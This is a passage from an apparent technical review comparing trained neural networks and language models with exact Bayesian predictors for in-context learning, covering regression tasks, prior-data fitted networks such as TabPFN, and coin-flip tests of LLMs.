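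The LSTM's failure at recall does not prove a lack of memory either. With 256 possible cues and 256 possible targets, 16 pairs take at most 256 bits to store, and the LSTM's state contains at least 128 real numbers. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe what each architecture achieved under standard training, not what it could achieve. They cite work showing that special starting weights improve Mamba's copying.

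According to Feder and Urbanke, *From Markov to Laplace* (Bondaschi et al., 2026) shows that a single Mamba layer can implement Laplace's rule for Markov chains. This result concerns what the architecture can represent. For k symbols, the model's state only has to hold k² counts and the current symbol.

*Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) gives a theorem that a trained state-space model approaches the Bayes-optimal predictor as the context grows. The theorem assumes the two things that are hardest to establish: that the model is expressive enough and that training reaches a global optimum. The observations are numbers that depend on a hidden state with unknown linear dynamics and normally distributed noise. If the dynamics were known, the optimal method would be the Kalman filter, which also updates its estimate linearly, so a state-space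 model is a natural way to represent it.

They also prove that state-space models can outperform transformers when the noise is correlated over time. The proof models a transformer as a method that fits a single constant to all past observations and ignores their order. The experiments on Markov chains show that trained transformers do use order, so the theorem does not establish that state-space models have a general advantage over them.

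### What internal evidence adds

The Bayesian predictor for hidden correspondences sums over 259 million cases. No network of this size can evaluate them one by one, so a network that matches the predictor's output must use another method. Feder and Urbanke hypothesize that the transformer compares how often different labels follow one another and gradually groups the labels.

If a recurrent network's predictions match the Bayesian ones after every possible continuation, its state must contain whatever the Bayesian predictor needs, since the network has no other record of the past. A mapping from the network's states to the Bayesian predictor's states must therefore exist. The successful half of Mikulik and colleagues' test adds only that this mapping is simple enough for a small network to learn.

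Even an untrained network can pass part of such a test. Mikulik and colleagues found that the states of bandit networks with random weights often translated about as well as those of trained networks. A large random network tends to reach a different state after each history, so a flexible translator can recover the history and compute the counts from it. Training also did not cause the compression to a few components, since in the prediction tasks these components already accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation before training.

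Later positions in a transformer can attend to the original tokens again, so the network does not need to store a complete belief at any one position. Finding one there is therefore more informative than if the architecture required it. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on fixed hidden Markov models. With three hidden states, the Bayesian belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that occur can form a fractal pattern. A linear function of the network's activations reproduced this pattern. In another example, the activations distinguished beliefs that imply the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones.

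A linear map from a network's activations to beliefs can do much less of the inference itself than a flexible map could. But recovering beliefs this way shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers would have to change the represented belief and check whether the predictions change as Bayes' rule requires. Shai and colleagues also kept their hidden Markov models fixed throughout training, so the networks inferred a hidden state but not a hidden task.

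Agarwal and colleagues found that the activations in Mamba's last layer form five clusters, one for each hidden state. They say in one place that the network was trained to predict the next symbol, and in another that it was trained to predict the hidden state. The clusters would be less surprising if it was trained to predict the hidden state, because the last layer would then have to separate the five possible answers.

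They also found that removing any single layer from a transformer trained on the pairing task increased its error more than tenfold. Every layer therefore contributes to the result, but this does not identify what each one computes. In another experiment, they trained a transformer with no attention in its top two layers on hidden Markov models. On sequences of the training length, its error was 0.0016 bits, so by that measure it too was close to the exact answer. But on sequences of 50 observations, its error was 1.79 bits, compared with 0.029 for the full network.

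## Trained transformers compared with exact answers in regression

For linear regression with normally distributed weights and noise, ridge regression gives the exact posterior mean, as does least squares if there is no noise. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) made linear regression a standard test for trained transformers.

### Linear functions in 20 dimensions

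Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on linear regression without noise. For each training sequence, they drew a weight vector w and a list of inputs x from standard normal distributions in 20 dimensions, and set each output to w·x. They trained with squared loss for 500,000 steps, using a batch of 64 new sequences at each step.

With fewer than 20 examples, many weight vectors fit the data, and the posterior mean is the shortest of them. From 20 examples on, only one vector fits, so the Bayes-optimal error is zero and all of the transformer's error is Bayes gap. That error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. The best single linear attention layer for 40 examples would have an error of 0.34. The transformer's gap is probably larger at 20 examples than at 40 because 20 random inputs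 in 20 dimensions are often close to linearly dependent, so solving for the weight vector magnifies small errors.

The transformer could not have reached this accuracy by recalling weight vectors from training. It saw 32 million of them, and predicting with the one closest to the true vector would typically give an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 weight vectors did almost as well, although the closest of those would give an error of about 0.5.

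In 50 dimensions, the loss barely fell during 500,000 steps of ordinary training. Garg and colleagues brought it close to the optimum with a curriculum that started with inputs from a five-dimensional subspace and added one dimension and two examples every 2,000 steps. Both runs used the same architecture, so the ordinary run failed because of optimisation.

### Sparse functions, trees and small networks

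Garg and colleagues also trained a transformer on linear functions with only three nonzero weights out of 20. After five examples, its error was 0.58, compared with 0.62 for Lasso, a standard method for such problems. After ten, the transformer's error was 0.09 and Lasso's was 0.08.

The Bayesian predictor does far better than either the transformer or Lasso. There are 1,140 ways to choose three inputs out of 20, and with probability one, only the true choice fits four noiseless examples exactly. A predictor that tries every choice therefore makes no error once it has seen four examples. The transformer's errors of 0.58 and 0.09 are thus entirely Bayes gap, which can't be seen by comparing it only with Lasso.

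The exact answer for decision trees is infeasible to compute. Each tree had 15 decision nodes, and each node tested the sign of one of 20 inputs, so there are about 3 × 10¹⁹ ways to assign inputs to nodes. After 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs. For functions computed by small neural networks with 100 hidden units, the transformer and a network trained on the 100 examples by gradient descent both had an error of 0.17. These results show that a trained transformer can match or beat familiar algorithms, but its Bayes gap on these tasks remains unknown.

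### The effect of noise and depth

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) investigated which known algorithm a trained transformer most resembles, using eight-dimensional linear regression with 40 examples per sequence. On noiseless data, the squared difference between the predictions of the best network, a 16-layer transformer, and those of least squares was less than 0.01 (scaled by the dimension) for almost any number of examples.

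Noise makes the test more informative, because the optimal prediction then depends on the prior. The Bayes-optimal ridge penalty is σ²/τ², where σ² is the noise variance and τ² is the prior variance of the weights. In one dimension, given one example with x = 1 and y = 2, the estimated slope is 1 if the two variances are equal and 1.6 if the noise variance is a quarter of the prior variance. Akyürek and colleagues varied both variances. In every case, ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty matched the transformer's predictions better than ridge regression with the other penalties they compared.

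They then varied the depth, again without noise. Networks with one layer were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. Least squares was optimal at every depth, so the shallower networks resembled other algorithms only because they had a Bayes gap.

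Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, suggest that small transformers resemble gradient descent because gradient descent is the best approximation to Bayesian inference their capacity allows. This follows from the theorem of Mahankali and colleagues described earlier for one layer of linear attention, but is still a hypothesis for deeper networks.

The trained networks seem to use a more compact method than the one Akyürek and colleagues constructed by hand. Their construction for ridge regression updates a d × d matrix after each example, which requires on the order of d² hidden units. Trained networks came close to ridge regression with a hidden size of only 16 when d was 8, and 32 when d was 16.

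### Mixtures of task families

Panwar and colleagues tested whether transformers also average correctly over different kinds of task. In their clearest experiment, the functions were linear in ten dimensions and came from two equally common families. The first weight was 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine weights were standard normal in both. The posterior mean for the mixture is the average of the two families' posterior means, weighted by how probable each family is given the examples.

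Suppose that in the first example the first coordinate of the input is 1, the squares of the other nine coordinates add up to 9, and the output is 3. The output has mean 3 under the first family and −3 under the second, with variance 9 under both. The odds are then e² to 1 in favour of the first family, which gives it a probability of 0.88, and the posterior mean of the first weight is 0.88 × 3 − 0.12 × 3 ≈ 2.3. A predictor that picked the more likely family would use 3 for this weight.

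For every number of examples, the transformer's errors and the weight vectors that Panwar and colleagues recovered from its predictions matched those of the mixture's posterior mean almost exactly. They conclude that a transformer doesn't need to recognise the task first and then solve it. The predictions are evidence against the network picking one family outright, but they don't show how it computes them. It could run a separate regression for each family and average the results in a later layer.

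Panwar and colleagues also traced a preference for simple functions to the task distribution. They trained transformers on sums of sine and cosine waves with frequencies up to 10. When all frequencies were equally common in training, a transformer given two examples favoured none of them. When low or high frequencies were more common, it favoured those.

When Panwar and colleagues could not compute the posterior mean for a task family, they compared the transformer with Monte Carlo estimates or, if those did not converge, with strong conventional methods. The sparse example shows that a conventional method can be far from optimal on short contexts. In another experiment, they trained transformers on 10 to 5,000 families of quadratic functions and tested them on unseen families. In place of the Bayesian predictor, they used another transformer trained on the full distribution. Agreement between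 the two doesn't establish that either is close to the posterior mean.

Trained networks departed from the Bayesian predictor for the training tasks in two ways. Networks trained on many quadratic families got better on unseen families but worse on the training families. In linear regression with 2⁷ to 2¹¹ training tasks, networks first matched ridge regression on new tasks but later diverged from it, as described earlier.

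*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) compared a ten-layer transformer with exact Bayesian inference on mixtures of regression tasks. The paper reports that exact inference became harder for the transformer to approximate as the number of dimensions or mixture components grew.

### Why matching the mean is not enough

Garg, Akyürek, Panwar and their colleagues all used squared loss, so their networks output a single number and the comparisons cover only the posterior mean. In the two-family example, suppose the prompt contains no examples yet and the new input is (2, 0, …, 0). The output must be 6 or −6. The posterior mean is 0, which is the best prediction under squared loss but can never be the actual output.

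A prediction can match both the mean and the variance and still have the wrong distribution. A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 36 has the right mean and variance here, but it assigns 68% probability to the interval between −6 and 6, where the output never falls.

A network can also predict poorly when only its variance is wrong. If the true predictive distribution is normal and the network predicts the right mean but half the standard deviation, its 95% intervals contain the target only 67% of the time, and its expected log loss is 1.16 bits above the minimum.

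A predictor can have correct coverage without being Bayes-optimal. One that ignored the in-context examples and always reported the prior distribution of outputs would still have 95% intervals that contain the target 95% of the time. The gap in expected log loss between a predictor and the Bayes-optimal one is a stricter test, because it is zero only if the whole predictive distribution is right.

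### Prior-data fitted networks

Prior-data fitted networks use log loss and output a full distribution. At each step, Müller and colleagues hide some of the outputs in a simulated dataset and train the transformer to predict them from the rest. The transformer has no position encodings, so the order of the examples cannot affect its predictions. To represent a continuous distribution, they divide the range of outputs into intervals that are equally probable under the prior, and the network assigns a probability to each.

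For a Gaussian process with a known kernel, the posterior predictive can be computed exactly. The trained transformers' means and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. In tests with up to 2,000 examples, their log loss was close to the optimum, and it was closer for networks trained on more datasets.

If the kernel's parameters are unknown, the posterior predictive has no closed form, but methods can still be compared. On data from the prior, the method with the lower expected log loss also has the smaller Bayes gap, even if the lowest possible loss is unknown. The PFN had a lower loss than both Monte Carlo sampling and the usual method of fitting one best set of parameters, and it was more than 200 times faster than either. This comparison ranks the methods but doesn't measure how far the PFN is from the optimum. Monte Carlo sampling would also get closer to the optimum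 if it ran for longer.

*SelectPFN* (2026) directly measures the gap between a trained network's answers and the exact ones. The network estimates, for each input, the probability that a function depends on it. Under one of the paper's priors, the exact posterior can be computed by going through every possible subset of inputs.

| Network | Average error in the probabilities | Log-loss gap to the exact posterior |
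|---|---|---|
| 25,000 training steps | 0.047 | 0.036 |
| 100,000 training steps | 0.037 | 0.024 |
| Larger network | 0.028 | 0.016 |

Longer training removed a third of the first network's log-loss gap, so at least that part was not approximation error.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka et al., 2026) compared PFNs with a reference posterior predictive under a realistic prior. The networks generally came very close to it. Some error remained even in larger networks, especially in settings that are rare under the prior and so barely affect the training loss.

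In those settings, independently trained PFNs disagreed, which is a warning sign even when the exact answer is unknown. If one network gives an event a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.7, at least one is wrong by 0.05 or more. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate, since both networks could make the same error. Hülskamp and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of several networks reduced the uncertainty and improved accuracy.

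*Universal priors* also reports a very close match between a trained transformer and an exact Bayesian estimator on priors that mix 2, 5 or 10 distributions. However, it measures the difference between them relative to the exact estimator's regret, and uses only priors for which that regret is large. The difference looks small partly because of these choices.

### TabPFN and benchmark scores

The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. Its developers generate each training dataset from a random structural causal model, a network of variables in which each is computed from some of the others plus noise. According to the review *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the first version could handle about 1,000 rows, TabPFNv2 (2025) 10,000 and TabPFN-2.5 50,000. TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, can handle up to a million. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026)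 followed in September. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies the two latest versions to explosives and similar materials, and describes TabPFN's training data as purely synthetic.

The technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes TabPFNv2 as the first such model to do better on standard benchmarks than tuned gradient-boosted trees, long the default method for tables. This result is not evidence that the network is close to its posterior predictive distribution. Nobody can compute that distribution, because doing so would require averaging over every causal model the prior can generate. Benchmark datasets also don't come from the prior, so a lower loss on them need not mean a smaller Bayes gap.

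TabPFN's scores show that its prior and network together suit real tables, but they do not show how much each contributes. A network can score well without matching the exact Bayesian predictor. As described earlier, the exact predictor for coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 does badly on fair coins, but a network that had learned nothing and always predicted 1/2 would get a perfect score. TabPFN's error bars also reflect both the prior and the network, and *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that they are closely tied to the designed prior.

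### Posteriors over hidden variables

A PFN predicts outputs but does not give the probabilities of the hidden tasks. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to sample from the posterior over the hidden variables themselves, such as all the coefficients of a regression. The network trains on simulated datasets paired with their hidden variables, and learns to move random points step by step until they are distributed like the posterior.

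They compared 1,000 samples per dataset with the exact posterior where it was available, and otherwise with samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that converges to the posterior if it runs long enough. They then used a classifier to distinguish the two sets of samples. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. The table also gives the best score for variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

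| Model | Simulated data: transformer | Simulated data: best variational method | Real data: transformer | Real data: best variational method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear models | 0.657 | 0.711 | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| Factor analysis | 0.568 | 0.987 | 0.751 | 0.902 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.825 | 0.985 | 0.881 | 0.957 |

For scale, an ideal classifier would score 0.657 on two normal distributions of equal width whose means were 0.57 standard deviations apart, and 0.825 if the means were 1.3 apart. The transformers beat the variational methods by this measure but still differ clearly from the reference. By Wasserstein distance, the transformer did worse than the variational methods for factor analysis on real data, but Reuter and colleagues suspect numerical problems in computing that distance.

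For Gaussian mixtures, the reference is itself uncertain. Swapping the labels of two clusters leaves the model unchanged, so the posterior has several equivalent peaks. A Monte Carlo run can sample some peaks too often, and then part of the measured difference comes from error in the reference.

On real data, the reference is still the posterior under the assumed model, so these tests measure how well the transformers perform on datasets unlike the simulated ones. Scores were worse than on simulated data for factor analysis and Gaussian mixtures, but not for generalised linear models, where Reuter and colleagues had used TabPFN's prior to simulate more realistic inputs.

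### Shifted inputs and scales

Garg and colleagues tested their transformer for 20-dimensional linear regression on several kinds of unfamiliar context. The table gives the transformer's errors after 40 examples. Least squares has zero error in every case.

| Change to the test data | Transformer's error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Weights multiplied by 3 | 0.0278 |
| Inputs multiplied by 2 | 0.043 |
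| Inputs multiplied by 3 | 0.58 |
| Inputs divided by 3 | 0.30 |
| Signs of the coordinates fixed in the examples but not in the new input | 0.004 |

The input distribution carries no information about w, so least squares is still the Bayesian answer when the inputs are larger or smaller than in training. But 40 examples contain 800 input coordinates, and the probability that their overall size would be three times the usual is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Errors on such contexts therefore have no measurable effect on the training loss. They are evidence that the transformer did not learn least squares as a general algorithm, but not that it is far from optimal on the training distribution.

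The transformer generalised to some extent. When all the inputs lay in a random ten-dimensional subspace, its error was only 0.0014 after 20 examples. When the variance of the inputs differed greatly between directions, it matched least squares for the first ten examples, but then its error levelled off.

Garg and colleagues also tested the transformer on examples with noisy outputs, although it had trained without noise. Its error was close to that of least squares and, like it, was highest near 20 examples. Ridge regression would have been more accurate, but the training prior gives no reason to use it. No weight vector fits more than 20 noisy examples exactly, so these contexts have probability zero under that prior, and Bayes' rule does not determine a prediction for them.

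Larger networks often did much better on contexts outside the training distribution, even when their error on contexts within it was only slightly lower. Two networks with nearly the same Bayes gap on the training distribution can therefore behave very differently outside it.

### Returning to an earlier task

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences that switch between several tasks and return to earlier ones. Each task is a series of five-dimensional states that follow the rule xᵢ₊₁ = Uxᵢ, where U is a random rotation or reflection. Each training sequence interleaves segments from up to 25 series. Each segment starts with a label that identifies its series, and the labels are reassigned at random for every sequence.

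Six consecutive states are enough to determine U. When a known series resumes, its label is therefore enough to predict the next state exactly, by applying U to the last state of that series. After the first resumed state, the label is no longer needed, because the series can be identified from that state.

Daniels and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer and tested it on sequences with up to 19 series, followed by the label and continuation of one of them. The transformer learned to predict the second state of the continuation well before it learned to predict the first. During that period it identified the series from the observed state but could not yet use the label, so it had a Bayes gap at the first state that had largely disappeared at the second. The researchers pruned the network to find the connections each prediction needs and found separate circuits for the two.

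The delay resembles the plateaus on Markov chains, where a partial solution also appears first. The first position after a label is a small part of most sequences, so a network can fail there and still have a low average loss. Comparing predictions with the exact answer at each position reveals such failures.

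## Language models, whose prior is unknown

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the prior. Large language models train on internet text, and nobody can write down the task distribution behind it. The hidden task would have to cover everything that makes one document differ from another, such as its topic, language, author and purpose. Without a known prior, researchers cannot compute an exact posterior predictive to compare with the model's predictions.

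Researchers can still measure a model's log loss on new text, but not how much of that loss is Bayes gap. A second model can provide only a lower bound on the gap. If the second model's loss on the same text is 0.1 bits per word lower, the first model's Bayes gap is at least 0.1 bits per word.

### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gave the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning in language models. Ortega and colleagues had already given a Bayesian interpretation for networks trained on explicit collections of tasks.

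Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 completes with "Polish". Their explanation is that short biographies often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer that it is reading a biography. The prompt contains the same clues, so the model makes the same inference.

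In the mathematical version, every document has a hidden concept drawn from a prior. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which generates the document. A prompt consists of n independent examples that share one concept, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. Prompts are unusual documents because a real biography rarely jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name.

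The proof compares how well each concept explains the prompt. Each example provides evidence for the right concept, but each jump between examples can provide evidence for a wrong one. If an example typically favours the right concept by a factor of 20, and a jump can favour a wrong one by a factor of at most 5, the odds typically improve at least fourfold with each example. If the evidence from examples outweighs the most that jumps can provide for every wrong concept, the most probable output under the posterior predictive converges to the best possible answer as n grows.

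The theorem assumes that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models and that the prompt's concept is one of those in the mixture. It also assumes that every transition is possible under that concept and that delimiters are not much more common under one concept than another. Xie and colleagues also assume that the language model fits the training distribution "exactly with enough data and expressivity". They therefore take for granted all three uncertain premises of the original argument, including that training finds the posterior predictive. The theorem shows that an ideal predictor of documents can also learn from prompts, which is not obvious, but it does not show that training produces such a predictor.

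In their experiments, they trained transformers and LSTMs on GINC, a synthetic dataset they built from five concepts, with about 10 million tokens. Both became more accurate as prompts contained more examples. Transformers trained on a single concept did not improve with more examples, and neither did transformers tested on concepts missing from the training data.

With a vocabulary of 50 symbols, a 12-layer transformer had a validation loss of 1.33 and an LSTM had 1.35. But when prompts contained 64 examples, the transformer was right on 81% of them and the LSTM on 96%, so at most one of the two networks can match the posterior predictive on these prompts. The prompts are so improbable under the training distribution that the training loss barely constrains what a network predicts after them.

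A four-layer transformer's loss fell only to 1.50, so its Bayes gap was at least 0.17. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) later trained networks on their own version of GINC and gave the smaller ones more passes through the data. Their four-layer transformer reached 1.33, the same as their 12-layer one. They concluded that the small networks in the original setup had not converged, which would make most of that gap an optimisation error.

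### A test that works for any prior

Some properties hold for every Bayesian predictor that treats its data as *exchangeable*, whatever its prior. Tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias are exchangeable, which means that the probability of a sequence does not depend on its order. Suppose such a predictor draws the next toss at random from its own prediction, adds it to the history and predicts again. By the *martingale property*, its second prediction must on average equal its first.

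After heads, heads, tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 3/5. Another head would raise this to 2/3, and a tail would lower it to 1/2. The average is

(3/5)(2/3) + (2/5)(1/2) = 3/5.

For the prior with two coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8, the predicted probability of heads is 0.68. It becomes 0.765 after a head and 0.5 after a tail, and the average of these, weighted by the predicted probability of each outcome, is again 0.68. A predictor that moved from 0.6 to 0.7 after a head and to 0.5 after a tail would have an average of 0.62. Tosses sampled from its own predictions would, on average, raise its probability of heads, although they contain no information about the coin.

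The proof has two steps. First, for any predictor that samples from its own predictions, the average of the second prediction is the probability that the predictor gives to heads on the toss after next. Second, exchangeability implies that the toss after next is as likely to be heads as the next one.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied this idea to Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompts contained 20 to 100 coin tosses, normally distributed numbers or invented medical records, along with a statement that the observations were independent and identically distributed. In the coin and number experiments, the models generated 200 continuations for each setting.

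In one test, Falck and colleagues compared the average of the first half of the continuations with that of the second half. In another, they checked whether a generated value's relationship to later values depended on how far apart they were. They compared the results with the range expected from a Bayesian predictor with a nearly flat prior.

On coin flips, most models passed when the continuation was half as long as the observed data, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three biases. Failures were more common when the continuation was twice as long as the data. At ten times the length, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B drifted steadily towards one of the two outcomes. On normally distributed numbers with mean −1, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the medical records.

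A third test measured uncertainty. The share of heads varies between continuations, and for a Bayesian predictor this variation should halve when the number of observed tosses quadruples. The variation fell more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses.

Falck and colleagues conclude that their tests falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. This is right for exact inference in these models, but the tests give less information about the size of the Bayes gap because, as they point out, small chances of failure accumulate over long continuations. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each toss has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 tosses. Falck and colleagues therefore put more weight on short continuations, where the coin results were much better.

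They also fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 coin sequences with biases drawn from the uniform prior. It then satisfied the martingale property more closely but still failed some of the checks.

### How language models weigh coin tosses

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Without any tosses in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on models without instruction tuning (later training to follow instructions), which gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Example tosses worked better. Three clearly improved the predictions, but even 100 did not make them fully match the true bias.

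To study how the models updated, they used sequences of 100 tosses in which the probability of heads switched from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They compared each model with a Bayesian rule that multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new toss. When γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin whose bias doesn't change. The best-fitting values of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, which corresponds to an effective memory of only about 1.4 to 11 tosses.

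For the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, γ was 0.47. Under the fitted rule, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.47 after a thousand heads and then one tail, but nearly 1 after one tail and then a thousand heads. Laplace's rule gives 0.998 in both cases.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most deviations to poor priors rather than faulty updates. This can be right only if the prior covers more than a fixed bias for the coin, since the order of the tosses doesn't matter when the bias is fixed. The prior could, for example, allow the bias to change during the sequence, as it did in this experiment, which would make older tosses matter less.

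The forgetful rule also shows that the martingale test can miss dependence on order. The rule passes because its prediction stays the same on average when the next toss is drawn from that prediction. It would fail the test of uncertainty, because its uncertainty stops falling once the sequence is longer than its memory.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models (3 to 70 billion parameters) with Laplace's rule over 100 coin tosses. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 1/2. The larger models distinguished the coins better but often gave predictions too close to 0 or 1 for coins of bias 0.25 or 0.75. Predictions also depended on whether the tosses arrived in one prompt or one at a time in a conversation, especially for the smaller models.

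In another task, the models had to use a user's movie ratings to infer which of four types the user belonged to, and then predict the user's rating of a new movie. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Predictions sometimes improved when the models were asked to assume the type they had judged most likely. A Bayesian predictor with the right prior would not benefit from this on average, since averaging over the types is already optimal.

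### Fitting a Bayesian learning curve

Arora and colleagues tested whether the Bayesian account predicts how fast a model learns from examples. In their simplified formula, the model's probability for the next example after n examples is

[ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn)].

Here P₁ is the probability of each example under the right task and P₂ is its probability under the alternatives, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are their prior weights, and K measures how much the model learns from one example. With P₁ = 0.8, P₂ = 0.2, ρ₁ = 0.1, ρ₂ = 0.9 and K = 1, the predicted probability of the next example is 0.26 with no examples in the prompt, and rises to 0.38, 0.58 and 0.73 after one, two and three examples.

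They compared this curve with three others that have no Bayesian derivation. The table gives each fit's typical error as a fraction of the average probability.

| Curve | GINC, fitted to all points | GINC, predicted from the first 5% of points | Seven language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
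| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian curve extrapolated best on GINC, where it recovered roughly equal prior weights, as it should have. On the seven Gemma and Llama models, which have 1 to 405 billion parameters, it did no better than the alternatives. Arora and colleagues therefore write, "we do not claim to have proven that LLMs are Bayesian learners".

The free constant K weakens the evidence further. It has the same effect as raising the likelihood to the power K, so the curve would fit just as well if a model gave every example half the proper weight. Arora and colleagues include K because an example can contain many tokens and some examples are more informative than others.

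### Teaching a model to update

Researchers can compare even a pretrained language model with an exact answer if they define the task and its prior. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model chose one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. Each of the 624 possible users had fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. This set was small enough for Qiu and colleagues to calculate the exact posterior, starting with equal probability on each user.

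The exact Bayesian assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B scored 37% both times, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The best language model, Llama 3 70B, improved from 45% to 58%. Neither asking models to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds instead of five helped meaningfully.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three models in two ways. *Oracle teaching* trained them to predict the user's actual choices, and *Bayesian teaching* trained them to imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table shows accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

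| Model | Original | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The same networks did far better with different weights, so the architecture was not what kept the original models near chance. Bayesian teaching also improved recommendations for hotels and web shopping, which the training did not cover.

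With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, oracle teaching should find the posterior predictive, because that predictor minimises log loss on users' actual choices. The network's top recommendation would then be at least as accurate as the Bayesian assistant's. But training used only ten conversations per user, and the choices are noisy labels: after one round, the user's choice differs from the Bayesian assistant's best guess 42% of the time. Bayesian teaching removes this noise by averaging over it in advance. The lower accuracy of oracle teaching therefore suggests limited data or incomplete training.

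*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the fine-tuned Gemma models more closely. The Bayesian-taught model made the same recommendation as the exact assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle-taught model. It was also better at recognising difficult cases. Its uncertainty correlated with the assistant's at 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the oracle-taught model.

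Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change either model's average accuracy, as Bayes' rule requires, although individual recommendations could still have changed. Tsvilodub and colleagues read approximate beliefs about the user from both models' activations. When they transferred the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs into the oracle-taught model, the oracle-taught model's recommendations improved but remained worse than the Bayesian-taught model's. The oracle-taught model therefore seems to have less accurate beliefs and to be worse at turning them into recommendations.

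### When later training changes the target

Most people use language models that have had further training after learning to predict text. This often includes reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers and penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier predictions. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives the standard formula for the ideal result. The probability of answer y to prompt x becomes proportional to

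π(y | x) exp(r(y)/β),

where π is the earlier model, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Even if π were the exact posterior predictive, the new optimum would usually be different.

For example, suppose a model follows Laplace's rule and is then trained with a reward of 1 for answering heads and 0 for tails, with β = 1. After heads, heads, tails, the ideal probability of heads rises from 0.6 to 0.803. If we feed the model's own answer back as the next toss, its second prediction averages 0.822 rather than 0.803, so the model violates the martingale property even though training worked perfectly. It also has a Bayes gap as a predictor of coins, but minimising that gap was no longer the training objective.

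Instruction tuning has mixed effects. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models that Falck and colleagues tested, generally did worst. But the other models also failed some tests, so instruction tuning cannot fully explain the failures. Gupta and colleagues found that instruction tuning shortened the memory of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B but lengthened that of Mistral-7B.

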